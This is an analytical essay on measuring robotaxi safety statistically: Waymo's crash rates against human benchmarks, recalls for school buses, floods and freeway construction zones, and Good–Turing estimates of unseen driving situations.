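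A count of three leaves a wide range of possible crash rates. The exact Poisson interval runs between two expected counts. At the lower one, 0.62, the chance of seeing three or more crashes is 2.5 per cent. At the upper one, 8.77, the chance of seeing three or fewer is 2.5 per cent. Dividing by the mileage gives between 0.002 and 0.032 serious crashes per million miles, so the top of the range is 14 times the bottom. Dividing by the 58 expected crashes instead gives the range for the reduction. The same calculation works for the other outcomes:

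| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 per cent | 85 to 99 per cent |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 per cent | 77 to 85 per cent |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 per cent | 79 to 85 per cent |

These intervals treat the human rate as exact. Waymo's method also allows for chance variation in the human count, but the adjustment makes little difference because the benchmark is based on billions of miles.

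Waymo's serious-crash rate is very uncertain, but it is clearly lower than that of human drivers, because the whole interval lies far below the 58 crashes expected at the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have about 2 chances in 10^(21) of recording three or fewer serious crashes. About 17 million miles could have been enough to show a difference. Human drivers would be expected to have 3.7 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet with none would be significantly better. A fleet as safe as Waymo's appears to be would have an 83 per cent chance of having none. Estimating its rate to within 20 per cent, by contrast, would take 96 serious crashes and about 8.7 billion miles.

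The reported percentage can therefore change even if the cars stay the same. Waymo reported a 92 per cent reduction in serious crashes for data through December 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent, or 47 fewer crashes, through March 2026. Both sets of figures imply three crashes, so the latest improvement came from three more months of driving without another. One more serious crash would put the reduction back at 93 per cent.

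Waymo combines miles from all its software versions because dividing the data would reduce statistical power. This makes it harder to judge a single version, but less so for serious injuries than for deaths. At Waymo's current 4 million miles a week, a version in use for six weeks would cover 24 million miles, in which human drivers would be expected to have about five serious crashes. If the version had none, its record would be significantly better than the human benchmark.

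### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference. Its category of serious crashes includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counted through June 2026 were fatal.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of automated vehicles in the federal data from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the study. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would average 1.1 fatal crashes and would have none about a third of the time.

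This human rate is about twice the national figure of 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, partly because it counts each vehicle involved. It is the better comparison for a fleet that counts every fatal crash it is involved in, and it reduces the minimum distance needed without a fatal crash from 291 million miles to about 136 million. Waymo has driven farther than that, so the result depends on how many fatal crashes it has been involved in. At the human rate, about six would be expected in 271.3 million miles. The chance of one or none is 1.8 per cent, and the chance of two or fewer is 6.3 per cent. One fatal crash would therefore be enough to conclude, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate, while two would fall just short. These results are approximate because the human rate covers whole urban areas through 2024 and excludes Atlanta.

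The count would include crashes that Waymo's car did nothing to cause. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Waymo's method classifies a crash by the worst injury anywhere in the sequence, so such a crash can count as serious even if the Waymo hurt nobody. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a fatal crash that began similarly in Dallas in August. Both crashes happened after the period Waymo analyzed, and Dallas is outside the areas its analysis covers.

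### Where the advantage is smaller

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types, and Waymo still uses this classification. The results through June 2026 vary a good deal:

| Crash type | Injury crashes: human benchmark | Injury crashes: Waymo | Airbag crashes: human benchmark | Airbag crashes: Waymo |
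|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 241 | 12 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 54 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | – | – |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | – | – |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | – | – |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 30 | 19 (not significant) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 57 | 34 |
| Head-on | – | – | 13 | 9 (not significant) |

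Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the benchmark. In most of them, another driver seems to have hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often, but that estimate rests on 13 crashes and its interval just includes the possibility of no difference. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an inflated airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

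Reviews like these rely heavily on the companies' own accounts. Jang had a language model classify the accounts and compared the results with the points of contact recorded in the same filings. According to the contact data, the automated vehicle struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of these that way. Jang attributes the difference to the way the companies describe their crashes, so the contact data are a better guide to who hit whom.

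A car can also contribute to a crash without touching anyone. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Either the freeway setting or the lack of contact with the Waymo would be enough to exclude this crash from the benchmark comparison. Waymo excludes crashes in which its car made no contact because police data exclude them for human drivers too. The rule is consistent, but it favours Waymo if its cars cause more of these crashes than people do, for instance by stopping in awkward places.

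### How wrong the benchmark could be

Driving more miles reduces the uncertainty due to chance but does not correct errors in the benchmark. The serious-injury benchmark would have to be 6.6 times too high for the difference to stop being significant, and the injury benchmark 4.8 times too high. The two main analyses differ by a factor of about 5.3 on injury crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27.

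Some of this gap arises because Teoh and colleagues didn't correct for unreported crashes or weight the benchmark towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Their area also includes Oakland and other places where Waymo hardly drove. Removing the 32 per cent correction from Waymo's figure still leaves about 4.6, so most of the gap comes from geography and other differences in method. Even against 1.27, Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 would be 47 per cent lower. That comparison is biased against Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that people might not report, but it shows how much Waymo's advantage depends on the benchmark.

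Teoh and colleagues provide the most useful outside check because they dealt with unreported human crashes by removing minor crashes from Waymo's count, rather than adding crashes to the human count. This left 64 crashes, a rate 68 per cent below the human one, with an interval from 60 to 75 per cent. The reduction was 81 per cent for injury crashes, but only 35 per cent for all crashes in San Francisco. They acknowledge that their judgements about which crashes people would report are subjective. They also had to use Waymo's mileage and crash reports, and two of them had written the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations for this reason.

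Waymo's cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 81 per cent of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent for occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had been as harmful as those of occupied cars, the sample would have had roughly 38 per cent more crashes with a possible injury. Applying that increase to Waymo's current count would reduce its 82 per cent advantage to about 75 per cent. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. Empty cars probably explain only a small part of the result, since airbag crashes are also down 82 per cent.

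Waymo cannot fully adjust the human benchmark for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41 per cent of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human ones. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do, the benchmark crash rate is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo. But the same percentages could mean that its cars do relatively worse in the dark, and nobody outside the company has the mileage data needed to tell which explanation is right.

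The benchmark doesn't apply to freeways, and California has since barred Waymo from them (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). The benchmark also describes average driving, including by people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo says this is the right standard for measuring its effect on current road safety. Teoh and colleagues accept the comparison as legitimate but point out that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a car "safe".

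The number of crashes in the smaller fleet limits the precision of the comparison. The length of the human record hardly matters, although a more common objection is that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the trillions of miles that Americans drive. Waymo tested this with an earlier result, 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and found that the difference would have remained significant even if the human data had covered only 10 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, makes the more serious complaint that the data themselves are hard to use. IIHS researchers had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents before they could begin.

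### Insurance claims and other operators

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared third-party liability claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers in the same zip codes. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a larger study, covering 25.3 million miles, which found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with human drivers in recent models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

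Waymo cites these results when asked why it doesn't publish who was at fault. Liability claims are relevant to fault because they concern harm for which somebody holds Waymo responsible. But the study is a collaboration with Waymo, so although it adds a different kind of evidence, it doesn't add much independence.

Operators have to report their crashes but not their driverless miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute counted 50 crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox that people would probably have reported to the police, but without the mileage, these counts don't show which company was safer.

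Researchers can still check whether driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half that among human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was also much lower. These shares don't measure how often the cars crash, because a fleet that crashed twice as often in every category would have the same mix. Waymo accounted for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in the study, even under the broader of Jang's two definitions, so the results are weak evidence about other operators. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised driving.

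## Failures that a good average hides

If every operator reported its mileage, regulators could compare overall crash rates fairly, but an overall rate can still hide a situation that a car handles badly. Suppose engineers divide a fleet's driving into strata, which are subsets of situations whose failure rates they measure separately. If stratum *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the exposure and has a failure rate *r*ᵢ, the overall failure rate is

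*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ

A stratum with a very small share of the exposure barely affects *R*, even if the car often fails there.

A hypothetical car fails 5 times per million miles in ordinary driving. Once per million miles it also meets a police officer directing traffic by hand, and it fails in one of every ten such encounters. These extra failures raise the overall rate only from 5 to 5.1 per million miles. Detecting that difference would take about 3.2 billion miles, according to the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths. An engineer who looked only at the encounters with officers would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing a failure in about 30 encounters, which a fleet of these cars would have in 30 million miles.

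The average can improve while the car gets worse at something. Suppose an update reduces ordinary failures from 5 to 4.5 per million miles but raises the car's chance of disobeying an officer from one in a hundred to one in ten. The overall failure rate falls from 5.01 to 4.6 per million miles, so the company can report an 8 per cent improvement, although the car is now ten times as likely to disobey an officer.

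Waymo's record since 2025 includes several failures of this kind, and its attempts to fix them have had mixed results.

### School buses

NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo's behaviour at school buses in October 2025. Media reports prompted it, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That month, Waymo's engineers were analysing an increase in illegal passings and traced one cause to the August software release.

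Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA covers 3,067 vehicles, all of which received new software between 5 and 17 November. The update made the cars prioritize waiting for a school bus over keeping out of its way. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after the company said it had updated the software. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update. But a late update can't explain the incident in Austin the following January, when a car passed a school bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals.

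In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The problem had recurred, but the update may still have made it less frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the update included about nine months of school. For example, if there were 10 incidents before the update and 15 after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to less than 2.

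Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an incomplete measure, because the first passing that Waymo traced to the August release did not result in one. Schools were also closed for much of the summer, when the cars would have met few stopped buses. Judging the improvement would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update.

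The update also mainly targeted one cause. A car may pass a bus because it has misjudged whether it is in the way, because it has not recognised the bus, or because a remote agent has given it a wrong answer. All three contribute to the failure rate at school buses, so eliminating one can still leave the rate too high.

### Flooded roads

Waymo introduced its interim flood restrictions on 20 April 2026, the same day one of its cars drove into flood water. The recall filing with NHTSA covers 3,791 vehicles. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it told Waymo to describe the permanent remedy in an amended filing.

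The problem recurred within weeks. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, so the interim restrictions may not have covered all of these streets. But when flooding was likely, the restrictions should have kept the cars off any streets they did cover.

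Restrictions like these reduce *w* in the formula but not *r*. Reducing *w* is the sensible first step because a company can do it in an afternoon, but local floods are hard to predict.

### Freeway construction zones

When Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its cars had already covered about 100 million driverless miles. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, as saying that the company had studied freeway hazards, including construction, deeply and "made sure" its cars could handle them all. In the same article, safety researcher Philip Koopman warned that miles at low speeds don't necessarily predict what happens at high speeds. If hardly any of the earlier miles were in freeway construction zones, *w* for those zones was close to zero, and the excellent overall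 record was compatible with almost any failure rate there.

In six incidents on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Its recall filing with NHTSA covers 3,871 vehicles. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June all of Waymo's driverless cars had software intended to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down if the car might already be inside one.

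The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US 101. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway service elsewhere in the country.

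On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision and concerns intersections where somebody directs traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May and adds that the car had stopped as instructed, crossing traffic blocked its view, and it moved off when the intersection looked clear. Waymo finished correcting this problem on 6 November, so there has been little time to see whether the fix works.

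The school-bus fault came with a single software release, whereas the flood and construction recalls cover systems produced since March 2022. The flood and construction weaknesses may have existed for years before enough cars drove in the conditions that exposed them. A company can look for newly introduced faults by comparing each release with the previous one, but that comparison won't reveal a weakness that both versions share.

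### Why crash statistics missed them

Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so these failures did not appear in its crash statistics. But Michigan Public (2025) reports that in one case in Austin, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. Schools in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 illegal passings in all. Even if none led to a collision, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a collision per passing would be about 11 per cent.

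Injuries from these failures would also be too few to detect in the crash total. If one passing in 50 injured a child, 25 passings would cause half an injury on average, whereas Waymo's cars were in 183 injury crashes through June 2026.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so even a serious crash in a freeway lane closed for construction would not have changed its published results.

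School officials, police, passengers and Waymo's own monitoring found most of these failures. Such reports can show that a failure exists, but not how often it happens per encounter, because nobody reports the buses that a car waited for correctly. The number of reports also depends on who is watching, so a district with cameras on its buses will find more violations than one without, even if the cars behave the same way in both.

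### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

In two earlier cases, such a weakness did lead to a collision. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software could not classify anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian, so it labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

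With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

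People often cross roads away from crosswalks, so this was an ordinary situation that the software was badly designed to handle. Safety drivers can keep such a weakness out of the crash record for a long time by preventing the crashes it would otherwise cause. The record then reflects how safe the car and driver are together, and provides little evidence about the car alone.

The Cruise case began with a much rarer event. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. It was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying put would have been much safer. California suspended Cruise's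 driverless permits later that month.

Cruise estimated in the filing that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles by then. The chance of having no such crash over that distance is between 61 and 95 per cent, so Cruise could easily have had none while the fault was still in its software. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would have one every few weeks or months on average.

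### Showing that a fix holds

The rule of three also works with encounters in place of miles. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, a car has to handle about 3,000 stopped school buses without a failure. Any failures during the test raise the number:

| Failure rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
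| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

This is feasible for school buses. If a car meets a stopped bus every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet 3,000 in under eight weeks. A company could reach that number sooner by sending out supervised cars on school mornings. Ten cars that each met 20 stopped buses a day would need 15 school days. The company would have to choose routes that resemble its normal service.

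As with the mileage tests, a car that is good enough may still fail the test. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high. At that rate, a fleet that meets 400 stopped school buses a week would illegally pass about 14 of them in a 36-week school year.

Construction zones are harder to test because the encounters are not independent. Five of the six incidents in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. If one car misreads a set of cones, the next car with the same software will probably misread it too. Suppose the fleet drives past 150 different closures, 20 times each, and every car responds to a given closure in the same way. That gives 3,000 encounters but only 150 independent tests, and 150 tests without a failure can only rule out failure rates above about 2 per cent. Engineers should therefore count different closures as well as cars.

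A company can easily be reassured too soon. The earliest incident in the count behind Waymo's November recall happened on or after 1 October, more than three months after freeway trips resumed. Companies also tend to introduce a fix just after an unusually bad run. Such runs are partly chance, so the failure rate will usually fall afterwards even if the fix does nothing. A company that compares the week before the fix with the week after it will overestimate the improvement.

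After each software update, it is also unclear how many of the earlier encounters still count as evidence. A company can re-run recorded encounters with every release to check that an old fault has not returned. This is useful, but it only tests forms of the problem that engineers already know about. In April, Waymo's cars missed signs for planned closures, and in May they drove between cones, so success on the April recordings would not have shown that the cars could handle the cones.

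Some fixes can't be tested on public roads because the crashes they address are too rare. At the rate Cruise estimated for crashes like its own, a fleet would have to drive between 30 billion and 300 billion miles to encounter 3,000 of them. Engineers can check such a fix only by staging the crash on a track or in a simulator.

California's restriction will remain until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", and the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which would let it encounter these situations at lower risk. But when a specialist takes over before a closure, somebody has to judge whether the car would have stopped by itself. Waymo and the department could make the evidence convincing by agreeing in advance on how many different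 closures the cars must handle correctly and how to count these takeovers.

### A safer fleet with a dangerous fault

Waymo's reply to criticism of these incidents is that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. This can be true at the same time as the criticism. If *h*ᵢ is the human rate of injury crashes in stratum *i* and *r*ᵢ is now Waymo's, the number of such crashes that the fleet avoids per mile is

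Σ *w*ᵢ × (*h*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)

A sum can be large and positive even if some of its terms are negative. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes through June 2026 than human drivers would have had. If its cars had been in ten more injury crashes at school buses than human drivers would have, the total would only have fallen from 841 to 831.

The term for school buses may not even be negative. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, as five did in the January incident in Austin, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. But NHTSA's query concerns whether the update fixed a defect, and a car could have a defect even if it handled school buses better than most drivers.

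The overall benefit is a strong argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but a much weaker one against restricting the cars where they do badly. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students travelled to and from school, and Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether the company had done so or planned to. A pause of a few hours a day would give up only part of the benefit. California's restriction is similarly narrow, since Waymo can still operate on surface streets, where it says it serves over half a million trips a week.

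Restrictions can also cause injuries, because some passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway will go by human-driven car, and those drivers may crash more often than Waymo's cars would have. Whether California's restriction prevents more injuries than it causes depends on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers crash on freeways, and Waymo's published comparison doesn't include either rate.

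The total also doesn't show who is hurt. Fewer crashes mostly benefit passengers and other road users, but construction workers are most at risk in a closed freeway lane, and they may never have ridden in a driverless car. Fewer injuries overall are a good reason to want the cars on the road, but they give those workers little reason to accept a danger the company could remove by keeping its cars off freeways until it has a working fix.

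## Estimating the share of situations never yet seen

The unseen mass is the total probability of all the kinds of situation that nobody has recorded. Engineers cannot define a situation of this kind as a stratum, stage it on a track or count how often cars meet it, as they can with closed freeway lanes, even when a fleet has little data on them. Manufacturers need some idea of the size of the unseen mass, because ISO 21448 requires them to evaluate unknown hazards as well as known ones.

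Suppose engineers log every surprise a fleet encounters, such as a mattress on the road or a horse rider, and sort them into kinds. The unseen mass is the probability that the next surprise will be of a kind that isn't in the log.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and Irving Good found a way to estimate this probability while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). If the log contains *n* observations, and *f*₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

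unseen mass ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

To see why, we can remove one observation at random and check whether its kind appears anywhere else in the log. The probability that it doesn't is *f*₁/*n*, because *f*₁ of the *n* observations are the only ones of their kind. This is the probability that an observation is new compared with *n* − 1 others. The next observation will be compared with *n* others, which makes hardly any difference in a long log.

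The algebra gives the same answer. A kind with probability *p* is absent from *n* observations with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the expected unseen mass is Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. It appears exactly once with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), so the expected value of *f*₁/*n* is Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/*n*.

If a log of 10,000 surprises contains 40 kinds seen only once, the estimated unseen mass, which is the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, is 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and meets a surprise every 10,000 miles would have about 400 surprises a week, one or two of them of a new kind.

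*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate is about 0.61/*n*. For *n* = 10,000 surprises, the typical error in that case is 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate. But the worst case occurs when thousands of kinds have been seen once. With only 40 such kinds, the typical error is nearer 0.1 percentage points.

The estimate gives the combined share of all unseen kinds, not the share of any particular one. By the rule of three, a kind that is absent from 10,000 surprises probably makes up less than 0.03 per cent of all surprises. An unseen mass of 0.4 per cent is therefore probably spread over at least a dozen kinds.

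### What counts as a kind

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers define the kinds of surprise, even if the car and the roads stay the same. Suppose they had filed every loose object under "debris", but now separate mattresses from ladders and daytime from night. The same 10,000 surprises might then include 600 kinds seen only once, and the estimate would rise from 0.4 to 6 per cent. If they put all the surprises in one category, the estimate would fall to zero.

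*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in recordings from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting 1,533 five-second recordings by activity gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. As the categories became finer, a larger share of the recordings fell into categories with few examples.

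In another set of recordings, divided into still finer kinds, about 95 per cent belonged to kinds seen fewer than five times. Pal and colleagues found the same percentage when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by main diagnosis, and they conclude that such gaps are a general property of learned systems in use. The match is weak evidence for this because they chose how finely to divide both data sets. Although the paper presents their calculation as a Good–Turing method, it gives every unrecorded kind a probability of zero, so these percentages don't include the unseen mass.

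Success in one situation is good evidence about another if the car handles both alike, but people are bad at guessing which situations a neural network will handle alike. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recalls a system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had no rain or construction zones. An engineer who classed these people simply as pedestrians would have thought the system had already encountered thousands of them.

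Familiar objects can also combine into an unfamiliar situation. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". A log that lists only objects would record a person, a pole and a stop sign in both cases.

### How a small share can cause most of the harm

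Suppose a car crashes in 1 of every 10,000 surprises of known kinds, but in 1 of every 20 of unseen kinds. If the unseen mass is 0.4 per cent, a million surprises would include 4,000 of unseen kinds, which would cause about 200 crashes. The other 996,000 would cause about 100, so unseen kinds would account for about two-thirds of all crashes.

Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The chance of winning the Powerball grand prize is about 1 in 292 million, so a record of a million tickets has a 99.7 per cent chance of containing no jackpot winner. But a $300 million jackpot adds about a dollar to the average value of each ticket, and an estimate based on that record would almost certainly leave out that dollar.

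Pal and colleagues propose weighting each kind by how harmful it is, but nobody knows the right weight for a kind that has never occurred. In the example above, the Good–Turing estimate gives the figure of 4,000 surprises but not the crash rate of 1 in 20. Engineers could estimate the crash rate from the 40 surprises that were the only ones of their kind, since the car had no earlier example of them to learn from. If it crashed in two of them, the estimate would be 1 in 20, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.6 to 17 per cent.

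### Fixing surprises one at a time

Companies can reduce the danger by fixing each problem when it first appears. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argued that this works well if there are few kinds of surprise and hardly at all if there are very many. He imagined two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. They differ only in how many kinds share that total probability. In both, the company tests for a billion miles and fixes every kind it sees:

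| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between encounters with a given kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass | 0 | 99 per cent |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

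With 100 kinds of failure, the company sees each one about ten times and can fix them all. With 100,000 kinds, it makes nearly 1,000 fixes but reduces the failure rate by only 1 per cent. Halving the rate in that case would take 69 billion miles, or about 330 years for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week.

The company couldn't work out which case it was in from the number of surprises during the test, but it could from the number of kinds seen once. Koopman's slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the statistical term for very many rare kinds adding up to a substantial probability. Companies could help settle whether the tail is heavy by publishing how many kinds their cars have encountered only once, and how they define a kind.

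The calculation assumes that each fix works and resolves exactly one kind of situation. A car trained to avoid ladders may also get better at avoiding planks, which would make progress faster than Koopman's example suggests. But fixes can fail, as the repeated problems with school buses and construction zones show. Koopman speculates that systems trained as a single network, from sensors to steering, may be especially hard to correct by adding training data.

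Whether fixing one surprise after another will eventually make a car safe depends on how many kinds of dangerous events there are. Liu and Feng, however, argue that the shape of the distribution is not essential, because the basic problem is how rare dangerous events are among the many possible situations. They are right that rarity makes learning difficult whether there are 100 kinds or 100,000. In some driving data, common objects outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods of rebalancing training data handle ratios below about a thousand to one.

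Koopman thinks a company has to catch only enough kinds of situation that people will accept the remaining risk. He expects this to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. In the meantime, companies rely on remote assistants for unfamiliar situations. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, but learned systems tend to be overconfident about inputs unlike their training data.

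### Is the list of scenarios complete?

Engineers who test cars in simulation need to know whether their list of scenario types is complete. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treated this as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many coupons somebody must draw at random to get at least one of every type. Their coupons are recorded traffic scenarios.

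The method starts from the share of recorded scenarios that belong to each known type. It adds an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, such as 1 in 1,000, and reduces the other shares to make room. A computer then repeatedly draws scenarios at random to find how many are needed for a 95 or 99 per cent chance of seeing every type, including the imaginary one. If the engineers have already recorded more scenarios than that without finding a new type, Hauer and colleagues consider the list of types complete down to the chosen probability.

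They tried this on four distributions of scenario types, three invented and one based on six types from American driving data. In three of the four, it took about 3,000 scenarios to find, with 95 per cent confidence, an undiscovered type with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to find one ten times rarer. The rule of three gives nearly identical numbers, so the simulation adds little in these cases.

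The exception was an invented city distribution in which half of the 30 known types were very rare. Collecting those rare types as well raised the requirement from 3,000 scenarios to about 46,000. The increase makes sense because a list with many barely seen types is probably missing others. Good–Turing estimation uses the barely seen types more directly.

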